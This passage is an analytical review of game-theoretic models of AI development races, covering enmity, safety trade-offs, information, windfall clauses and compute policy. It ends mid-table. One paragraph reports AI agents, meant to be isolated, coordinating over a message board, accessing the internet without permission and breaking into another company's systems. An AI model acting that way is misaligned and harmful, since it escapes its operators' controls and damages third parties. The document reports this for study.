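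Small investors care about an outcome only if owning the shares would leave them better or worse off in it. After an intelligence explosion, a shareholder would be no better or worse off than someone who bought government bonds, so investors ignore the explosion when deciding whether to invest. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, Miller illustrated this to Muehlhauser with a bet that an asteroid will miss the Earth. You should be willing to stake everything you have, because if you lose, you'll be dead anyway.

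The chapter compares two research plans. The careful one has a 50% chance of riches and a 50% chance of failure. The reckless one has a 1% chance of each and a 98% chance of an explosion. An investor choosing between the firm's shares and a bond should value both plans equally, because the shares beat the bond half the time in the cases where money still matters. If the reckless plan were slightly cheaper, it would attract more money.

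Worse, the firm may have a reason to avoid safe designs. Suppose it can choose between riches and an intelligence explosion once it has built the AI. Investors will believe a promise to choose riches if the explosion would kill everyone, but not if it would create a utopia, because everyone, including them, would prefer the utopia. So a firm might reassure its shareholders by making its software incompatible with a known method for building friendly AI.

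Muehlhauser asked why anyone would fund a project that might kill them. Miller compared such a project to a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps also a monster that would destroy civilisation. An investor who refuses to fund the digging changes almost nothing, because somebody else will pay for it or another company will dig. She faces the danger whether or not she invests, so she may as well invest and get a share of the metal.

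The argument works for a choice between shares and bonds, but less well for a choice between investing and spending. Suppose an investor has $1,000 and can buy either shares that triple in value if the firm succeeds or a bond that returns her money without interest. Under the careful plan, she can expect $1,500 from the shares or $1,000 from the bond. Under the reckless plan, she can expect to have only $30 to spend from the shares or $20 from the bond. The shares are still one and a half times as good as the bond, but spending the money on a holiday now is much better than either. Hanson's review, *Miller's Singularity Rising*, describes a similar idea in *Singularity Rising*: development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors think everyone else will gain or lose just as much as they do.

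In his reply, which Eden and colleagues printed after Miller's chapter, Hanson accepts Miller's logic but not his assumptions. Miller imagines one publicly traded firm that builds the whole system in one go and transforms the world overnight. Hanson expects an industry of many firms, each improving a small part of the product. He also thinks a private firm is more likely than a public one to attempt such a project. According to figures he cites, a controlling shareholder runs 83% of American private firms, and such an owner would consider outcomes in which money is worthless. When Muehlhauser raised the objection about speed, Miller conceded that the history of technology supported Hanson's view, but still thought an intelligence explosion within days was a significant possibility.

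I think Hanson's point about ownership answers only part of the argument. An owner who controls the firm can prevent it from causing a disaster, so she has more reason to be careful than a small shareholder does. But she still counts only her own death, not everyone else's, and she may still believe that another firm will dig if hers doesn't.

### Racing without enmity

The chapter also describes how competition can make firms reckless even if none of them minds another's success. Miller illustrates this with people summoning genies of unknown strength, but a simpler example is a firm that thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, a modest design works and an ambitious one gets out of control and kills everyone. If it is hard, a modest design is useless and an ambitious one works. Success is worth 1, a useless product 0.3 and disaster 0.

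A firm with no competitors should choose the modest design, which is worth 0.65 on average against 0.5 for the ambitious one. If the firm has competitors whose designs together have a 50% chance of killing everyone when AI is easy, the value of the modest design falls to 0.40, because its success in that case is worth nothing if everyone is dead. The ambitious design is still worth 0.5, because it would kill everyone in that case anyway. The firm therefore switches to the ambitious design, and any competitor that reasons the same way increases the danger for the rest.

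The effect disappears if the firms' designs would all get out of control or all stay under control, because a firm's rivals would then destroy the world only if its own design would have done so too. When several firms succeed, each earns less, which makes a gamble less attractive. But several firms are most likely to succeed if AI is easy to build, which gives each another reason to plan for the case where it is hard. Miller thought competition would probably make each firm accept more danger, and he was unsure only about the added effect of these smaller rewards. He thought competition would clearly push the American and Chinese militaries towards more ambitious designs, because each would suffer greatly if only the other succeeded.

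### Changing a firm's payoffs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a general table of payoffs for two AI companies that can each develop responsibly or cut corners. A company should develop responsibly if that has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to do the same. It has more reason to do so when it trusts the other company more and when both would gain more from being responsible together. It also has more reason when it would lose less by being the only responsible company, would gain less by being the only careless one, and expects a worse outcome if both are careless.

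They argued that drug companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety because courts, regulators and customers have made safety failures expensive. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI, where buyers could not easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how strong such a pressure has to be. At e = 1, a fine of 0.05 for going fast reduces the lone fast developer's payoff from 0.48 to 0.43, below the 0.45 it gets by going slowly. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which going slowly is best if the rival does the same. A fine above 0.12 makes going slowly best whatever the rival does. Neither fine is enormous compared with the prize, which is worth 1, but a government would have to detect that a developer was going fast and collect the fine before the winner became too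 powerful to punish.

Making safety work faster or less expensive would also encourage developers to go slowly. Miller doubted that governments would manage to regulate AI research, because no body can impose its will on the whole world and small groups could work in secret. He hoped that charities working on friendly AI could lower the cost of the safer research paths. In the example, if faster safety work cut a lone fast developer's chance of winning from 80% to 60%, going slowly would be best even at e = 1.

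Askell and colleagues warn that disagreement about the danger can also prevent cooperation. Suppose two developers both have e = 0.5, but one thinks a fast winner would avoid disaster 80% of the time and the other thinks 60%. By its own estimate, the optimist gains by going fast whatever the other does. The pessimist would go slowly alongside another pessimist, but if the other developer is certain to go fast, it does slightly better by going fast too. The race starts because one side underestimates the danger, even though neither dislikes losing any more than before.

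The discussion so far has assumed that a developer's safety work protects only that developer, but safety research can leak, or its discoverer can give it away. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace models a race in which half of each side's safety effort also benefits the other side. In her example, a side does best to put everything into safety, even though doing so leaves it no chance of winning, its opponent is putting everything into speed, and unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. Getting the opponent halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

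Sharing safety research can prevent an all-out race, but a developer that shares a lot may end up doing the safety work for a reckless rival. Her example doesn't show this drawback because the opponent in it is racing anyway. In the worked example at e = 0.5, suppose that a slow developer's research closes half the safety gap for a fast rival, raising the rival's chance of avoiding disaster from 60% to 75%. Going slowly against a fast rival is then worth 0.48, compared with 0.45 for joining the race. But going fast against a slow rival is worth 0.69, compared with 0.675 when both go slowly, so each developer wants the other to be the careful one. If the research closes only a third of the gap, going slowly is best whether the rival is fast or slow.

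### Stopping instead of slowing down

In the worked example somebody always builds the AI. Several writers consider a different choice, in which restraint means not building it at all. Grace's post starts with an ordinary arms race, where weapons cost 1 to build and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. Each side does better to build whatever the other does, since a lone builder gains 9 and an unarmed side facing an armed one loses 10. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10. A lone builder now loses 1 on average, so each side does better to hold back if the other does. If the other side builds, holding back loses 10 and building loses 6 on average, so it is better to build. The original race is a prisoner's dilemma, and this one is an assurance game. With these payoffs, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until the chance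 of doom reaches 45%, and above 90% neither side should ever build.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) generalises this in reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks nobody can stop the race. Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building advanced AI and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back cannot retaliate. He concluded that mutual restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. The post replies that restraint is the best answer to restraint whenever the chance of doom is more than W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is, both compared with nobody building. The threshold is 50% if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

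The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to a rival, although enmity matters a great deal in the worked example, because the two sides have agreed to different things in each case. If both merely slow down, one of them still wins, so a government that dreads losing will lose half the time, whereas nobody loses if both stop. At e = 1 in the worked example, an agreement to go slowly is worth 0.45 to each side, and a cheat gets 0.48. Under an agreement to stop, a cheat would have no competitor, so it could take its time and get 0.9. That agreement can therefore hold only if both sides value the world as it is now at more than 0.9, or nearly as much as their own victory. Bitter enemies who are that content with the present might keep an agreement to stop when they could not keep one to go slowly, though stopping also gives up whatever good the AI would do.

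Fear of losing still matters under a ban, because it determines how much a government must trust its rival to hold back too. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9, and that building carries a 20% chance of doom. A government should then build only if it thinks its rival is at least 56% likely to build. If losing is worth −5, that threshold falls to 29%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is right that fear of losing cannot turn this assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still make the peaceful equilibrium much harder to reach.

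The ratio of doom to victory is also a matter of opinion. One commenter on the post points out that building superintelligence soon could let an ageing leader live more or less for ever. Such a leader might value winning so highly that they would accept a risk most of the population would not.

Katzke and Futerman use a table in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the other state is more than 11% likely to hold back too. They conclude that treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

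But the 11% depends on how much the parties gain from mutual restraint, and another example in the same paper is much less encouraging. In it, an American government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it regards a Chinese success as no better than loss of control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would do the same. The two examples show that the reliability an inspection system needs could be almost anything, depending on how bad the parties think it would be to lose and to race.

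Katzke and Futerman's best reason for expecting an assurance game is that racing carries risks, such as war, that simple payoff tables leave out. Suppose a state that races alone at e = 1 has a 10% chance of provoking an attack that ruins everything. Its payoff in the worked example drops from 0.48 to 0.43, and going slowly becomes the better choice if its rival is also slow. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states could change the payoffs like this when survival is at stake, so they rely on inspection, which lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. States often resist inspection because it can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most weapons, since building it would require huge data centres that rivals can see without being let in. They acknowledge that this would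 change if developers learned to train such systems on many scattered computers.

Neither these models nor the developers' haste can show which game the real developers are in. In the worked example, both developers going fast is an equilibrium at e = 0.5 and at e = 1, so an observer could not tell the two cases apart. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can do the same. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull hard doesn't show that pulling is wise.

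### When the game repeats

Companies usually compete with the same rivals repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a race to stay ahead, with no finish line. They also note that cooperation is generally easier in repeated games because each side can reward restraint and punish cheating.

Suppose the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma at e = 1 compete afresh with each new product, and a failure ruins only the current one. A firm that goes fast while its rival goes slowly gains 0.03 in that round. If the rival responds by going fast in every later round, the firm that cheated loses 0.15 each time, getting 0.30 instead of 0.45. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once there is more than a one-in-six chance, after each round, that there will be another. Restraint can therefore last even if the firms expect few further rounds, provided each can see what the other did.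 This condition is hard to meet, because outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly a company has tested its system. A firm that punishes every suspected lapse may start a race by mistake, which is why Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness.

Repetition helps least in the situation that Miller feared. If one side can gain a decisive lead, or a disaster can kill everyone, there may be no next round in which to punish anybody. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would have a similar effect, making the contest more like a game played once. Restraint can fail even before the last round. If both firms know which round will be the last, neither has anything to lose by going fast in it, so neither can credibly promise to be careful then in return for care in the round before. Companies that have been careful through a long series of ordinary products could therefore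 start to race once they believe that the next system will settle the contest.

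## How much safety rivals give up: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The two-by-two example gives developers only two speeds to choose from, so it shows when they will hurry but not how much care they will give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose any degree of care and calculates the resulting chance of disaster. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later models of AI races extend it.

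In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and computers. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the two-by-two example, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

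The size of µ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Full precautions always lower a team's score by one point. If µ is 0.5, the most able team possible scores only half a point more for ability than the least able, so a weak team that drops its precautions will beat a strong one that keeps them. If µ is 4, the more able team will usually win whatever precautions either team takes.

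A rule requiring total safety from every team would take one point off each team's capability and leave the order of finish unchanged. In this model, therefore, no team loses anything by being careful as long as they all are, and all of the danger comes from the race. Real developers would also mind the delay, because they want the benefits of AI sooner. The model leaves this out, so it can't show what risks a developer with no rivals would take.

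### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, since an organisation knew its staff and budget but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Because all n teams in this case are in the same position, in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

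To find s, suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its score rises by ε, so it overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/µ, however many teams there are.
2. Overtaking a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, because the rival's AI would have been just as safe. The expected gain is therefore εes/µ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

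The team will cut its safety further if the gain is larger than the loss, and add some back if the gain is smaller. In equilibrium the two are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

Two bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 0.5 therefore choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Each expects a payoff of 0.125, but would expect 0.5 if both had to follow a rule of total safety. Simple assumptions thus lead to the strong form of the race argument, in which competitors give up most of their safety. But this result requires a low µ as well as high enmity. At µ = 2 the same enemies would take every precaution, because cutting corners would gain them too little.

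### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

Under *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team will seldom win, so it has little to lose by making its AI less safe, while a strong team has more to lose and takes more care.

With two teams, the same comparison of gains and losses gives the equilibrium. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Scores rise by 1 − s′ for each point of capability, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes any rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher. The chance that the rival lies in that range is ε/((1 − s′)µ), and overtaking it is worth es. A team with capability x would have won anyway with probability x/µ, so the cut lowers its expected payoff by εx/µ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives es = x(1 − s′), whose solution is s = x/(1 + e). With n teams, the solution is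 s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again capped at 1. The most capable team always wins, but it gives up some safety to stay ahead.

Under *public information*, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the gap between the best two teams matters. If the leader has safety level s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is larger than e. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.1. With the same lead over a mild rival (e = 0.25), it chooses 0.4.

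The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams when µ is 0.5, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know whether they are strong or weak. Each then has an even chance of winning, so it always has something to lose by being careless. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose, and two teams that learn they are nearly level each know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

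The effect of knowing other teams' capabilities depends on how much capability matters. The paper's abstract states that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, though the paper's own discussion qualifies this. In the lower two rows, learning the rival's capability as well as one's own makes the race safer, because many teams find that they are too far apart to be worth racing. When capability matters more, learning the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous. At µ = 4 and e = 1, the risk is 0% if nobody knows anything, 8% under private information and 23% under public information. Private information is then dangerous only if the winner is weak, which requires every team to be weak, while public information is dangerous whenever the best two teams are close. With two teams, doubling µ cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter, but only halves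 the chance that they are close.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep it private where capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust. Their other advice, which depends less on these details, is to steer research towards approaches where taking risks gains little, and to reduce enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects or common aims.

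### Why teams on good terms still race

The risk under private information, shown in the middle column of the table, hardly falls as enmity falls, and it approaches 67% as e approaches 0. This is very odd, because teams with almost no enmity care almost entirely about whether somebody builds a safe AI, and all of them would be happy if everyone took every precaution.

Low enmity makes winning matter less, but in this equilibrium it also brings the teams' scores closer together. A team's score is x − x/(1 + e). At an enmity of e = 0.01, all scores lie between 0 and about 0.005, so a team can overtake all the others by giving up just half a percentage point of safety.

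The teams can't all stay at total safety. Suppose they start there, with e = 0.01. A team whose capability is below 0.01 almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by cutting its safety a little, and it gains slightly when the cut lets it win. Once the weakest teams cut, the teams just above them have a reason to cut too, and so on up to the strongest. The weakest team can reach a score of 0 by dropping all its precautions, so a team with a capability of 0.4 can be sure of beating it only if its own safety is no higher than 0.4. The stronger team wants to win because the weak team's AI would be far more dangerous than its own. Teams that bear each other no ill will can therefore still rush, because each wants to stop a less careful team from winning.

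The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Its variable m, called *decisiveness*, sets how much a small lead raises a team's chance of winning. A team ahead by 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 version.

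When luck also affects who wins, even the weakest team might win while being perfectly safe, so it has something to lose by cutting safety. Suppose that m is 10 and every other team chooses total safety. By cutting its safety by 0.01, a team can raise its chance of winning by at most about a tenth, say from 20% to 22%. It gains at most 0.02e and loses about 0.002, so no team wants to cut safety when enmity is below 0.1. In general, total safety by every team is an equilibrium whenever e is below 1/m. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that safety becomes complete as enmity disappears. The 67% limit is therefore specific to a race without luck, and the 73% in the table is probably a poor guide to how developers on fairly good terms would behave.

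### Luck and knowledge

Luck also changes how information affects safety. In an example with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until the race's decisiveness, m, reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, even a team level with its rival can't rely on cutting corners to win, so knowing that the race is close does less harm. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, though with public knowledge the risk falls slightly at very high m.

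Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise as the goal gets closer. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work fairly well, and the United States spent heavily on it. This timing fits their account, but the United States was also at war with Germany by then, which would have raised enmity too.

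Their example of the danger of private information is the missile race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. This shows that a country that thinks it is behind may hurry, but it is only loosely connected to the model. The evidence covers how many missiles were built but not how carefully they were made. The Americans were also wrong about their own position, whereas a team in the model under private information knows how strong it is.

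### More teams

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. At µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% with no information, from 78% to 86% with private information, and from 67% to 83% with public information. With more teams, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by neglecting safety, and the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability.

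Adding teams raises the risk except when information is private and ability matters a lot. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk under private information is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%), because only weak teams are careless and the best of five is seldom weak. Under public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 12% to 27%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number. Splitting teams up would help only in special cases, and only if the new teams no longer knew how capable the others were.

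### Changing the assumptions about safety

In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For bitter enemies, the 75% in the table would fall to 50% and both 83% figures to 67%. So faster safety work helps here too, as it does in the two-by-two example.

More realistically, the first precautions might lower a developer's score only slightly, and the last ones much more. Suppose that a safety level of s lowers the score by s² points, so that total safety still lowers it by one point. If nobody knows any developer's capability, the risk at e = 1 then falls from 75% to 65%, because even bitter enemies take the precautions that lower their scores least. But at e = 0.25 the risk rises from 0% to 29%, because even mild rivals skip the precautions that lower their scores most. Under this assumption,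 developers would seldom abandon all safety or be perfectly safe.

Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which losers run dangerous tests, so that overall safety is an average of the two teams' levels. If both count equally, then at e = 1 and µ = 0.5 the risk with no information rises from 75% to 88%. A team's precautions now partly protect a rival's victory, which a bitter enemy doesn't value, so it takes fewer of them. (Dangers that build up over time while rivals compete need a different kind of model.)

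### Unequal enmity and a wider scale

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. If enmities differ under public information, the leader's safety depends on its pursuer's enmity and not on its own, because the leader has to be fast enough to make overtaking unattractive. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8 if its pursuer's enmity is 0.25, but only 0.2 if its pursuer's enmity is 1. This makes Hanson's worry about self-fulfilling total war more precise. A belief in total war is most damaging in the country that is slightly behind, and persuading the leader to calm down would not help.

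Differences in how much each side fears a disaster have a similar effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies fear disasters less than democracies do, and find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

The model also caps enmity at e = 1, but a government that would rather be dead than defeated has an enmity above 1. The no-information formula still works at such values. With µ = 0.5, two teams at e = 2 would each choose a safety level of 0.125, and each team's expected payoff from the race would be no higher than its payoff from a certain disaster.

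At the other end of the scale, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a disaster may be much worse than losing. They value a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 1 − W and a disaster at −C. Although they present a C above 1 as an advance on the 2013 model, that model's scale already covers it, because e measures how bad defeat is compared with disaster. In their notation, e equals W/(1 + C). If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −3, then e is 0.25.

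They add a simpler choice, in which each state either races, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. By their formulas, evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with a modest amount of luck both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. On the 2013 scale, the assurance game runs from e = 0.10 to e = 0.39.

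A large lead produces a fourth result. If one state would win 90% of the time at equal speeds and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races. Two equal states with the same C could trust each other to pause, so in this case a lead for the more careful side does not stop the race.

Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium and conclude that one could be in each state's own interest. But in their model, when both states pause, one still wins and the other loses. Their pause is therefore an agreement to go slowly, as in the two-by-two example, rather than to stop. A state that dreads losing should find a real moratorium more attractive than they calculate.

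### More than one move

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine that real teams would reach the same outcome gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. But developers also learn as they go, and waiting can make the same technology safer.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe from the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes this into account. Two states gain knowledge at random over many periods. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, whereas in the 2013 model the risk is greatest when rivals know they are level. A laggard that hates the leader and has a technology good enough to win may risk using it before understanding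 it. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with less danger, so it has less reason to take that risk. A laggard waits if it has little hope of winning or little enmity toward the leader.

The draft also finds that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, the states avoid their most powerful versions as long as each attempt carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both use those versions at every stage. Research that lowered it from 21% to 16% could therefore leave everyone in more danger. This is *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when something becomes safer. Large improvements still help. Small ones also help if the states are already using the dangerous versions, which is more likely when they are bitter enemies. The 2013 model has no such effect because its teams can't choose to leave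 a technology unused.

### Sharing the winnings

If racing is dangerous because winning is so much better than losing, one remedy is to make the winner share the gains. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues, concerned mainly with fairness, proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the 2013 model to see how it would affect safety.

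Suppose that two firms with e = 0.5 each pledge half of the prize to good causes, and that both value donated money at 75% of money they keep. Winning is worth 0.875. Losing is worth 0.625, up from 0.5, because half of the rival's winnings go to something the loser values. The loser now gets 71% of what the winner gets, so the firms behave as if their enmity were 0.29. At µ = 0.5 under public information, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 46%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.40, even after the donation, because the prize is much more likely to survive.

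So selfish firms might agree to the clause. Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous, since they have more to gain from safety. In an example with µ = 2 and e = 0.5, two firms that did not yet know their capabilities would pledge the whole prize if they valued the good causes at least about 60% as much as their own profits. A firm that already knows it is ahead may still want to join, unless its lead is so large that it can be totally safe without the clause.

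Private information makes the clause much less useful. In the first example, the same pledge reduces the risk only from 78% to 74%, because lower enmity hardly helps in that version of the model. The pledge should reduce the risk more, though, if luck plays a large part in the race.

A more serious problem is that the winner might not pay. The clause can take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm has to fear being the only one to promise. But a firm with a decisive lead might be able to ignore the courts, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that firms would not want to leave the clause, but the proof compares keeping it with having no clause during the race. A firm that has already won with a safe AI would be better off keeping the money. The clause therefore suits commercial rivals who will still be subject to the law afterwards. Governments that fear conquest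 would have to share power, which is harder to put in a contract than a share of profits.

### The price of computing

Governments and cloud companies can also influence a race by changing the price of computing power. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, rather than having fixed capabilities. β measures how strongly performance responds to more computing power, α measures how strongly safety does, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance increases.

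When developers are alike, more expensive computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, that a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, and that it doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, the danger from the extra power outweighs the benefit of the extra safety work, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 90% to 86%. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 91%. A tax on computing would therefore make the race safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

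The authors cite one piece of evidence on which case is closer to the truth, a 2022 experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. That is encouraging, but whether a chatbot avoids harmful answers may be weak evidence of whether people can control a system far more capable than themselves.

A very large subsidy to one developer removes nearly all the danger, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing for safety. A wide gap between the leader and the runner-up has a similar effect in the 2013 model. But a moderate subsidy can increase the danger. If safety becomes much harder as performance rises, the favoured developer may spend much of the money on performance, while its rivals skimp on safety to keep up.

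Subsidising the developer that cares most about safety can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that it usually works if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its rivals do. If their views on this differ only slightly, the subsidy often makes things worse. If the developers instead differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the *less* worried one. The subsidy gives it an advantage, so it feels less pressure to cut corners, while its more worried rival is reluctant to cut them even when behind.

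These findings come from computer solutions for many sets of numbers, not from general proofs, and they rest on the assumption that developers care about performance only because it helps them win. A developer that also wanted powerful AI for its own sake might spend even a very large subsidy on making its AI more powerful.

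## What a lead is worth: dominance, profit or time for safety

In the models of the last two sections, whoever finishes first gets a larger prize than the others. How much a real winner would get depends on whether finishing first brings a decisive lead, which is the first premise of the race argument. Hanson and Shulman began arguing about this premise on the day of Miller's post, and AI companies have since provided some evidence.

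### A year ahead with emulations

In the posts and comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within ten years, and the others would learn from their failures what to avoid. Once one project had an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, investors would pour money into the race. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so competitors could copy the one that worked without starting again. He doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

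The leader would then try to cut its costs until its emulations were cheap enough to sell. Selling would risk leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be too large to resist. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product, and a competitor might meanwhile find a cheaper method. The eventual winner could earn trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Hanson could not see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over the world unless there was a powerful cartel or a strong world government.

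Hanson's main reason was that knowledge spreads. He argued that humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy what humans had learned, whereas the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy their farms and factories. Most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about what such tools would look like, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

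Engelbart could not copy his engineers, but Shulman thought that a project with cheap emulations could scan a few brilliant people who shared its aims and run millions of copies of them, forming a larger and more united group than any cartel in history. Such a group might also keep its secrets. Shulman blamed the Manhattan Project's leaks to the Soviet Union on the many nuclear scientists who supported communism, and noted that the project had more success keeping its work from the Nazis. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and that a firm seeking profit would scan people chosen for their sanity and earning power. Shulman answered that the project could test its emulations constantly and keep restoring them from saved versions.

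No emulated engineers exist to test this on, but AI agents provide limited evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident in which OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. So a large group of similar minds can cooperate closely, as Shulman expected, but its owner may not benefit.

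### The feedback loop

Shulman described the growth of such a project with three quantities. Knowledge (S) is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. Hardware (H) is the amount of computing the project has. Efficiency (E) is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. (Shulman used small letters, but s and e already stand for safety and enmity here.) The number of researchers at work is H × E, so knowledge grows at the rate

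dS/dt = H × E(S),

where efficiency depends on how much the project has learned. Better knowledge makes emulations cheaper to run, so the same computers can run more of them, and they add to knowledge faster.

Suppose a project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware to run 20,000 emulated researchers. The table shows how long each doubling of knowledge takes and how much efficiency has risen after a year, under three guesses about how much each doubling improves efficiency.

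| Each doubling of knowledge multiplies efficiency by | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
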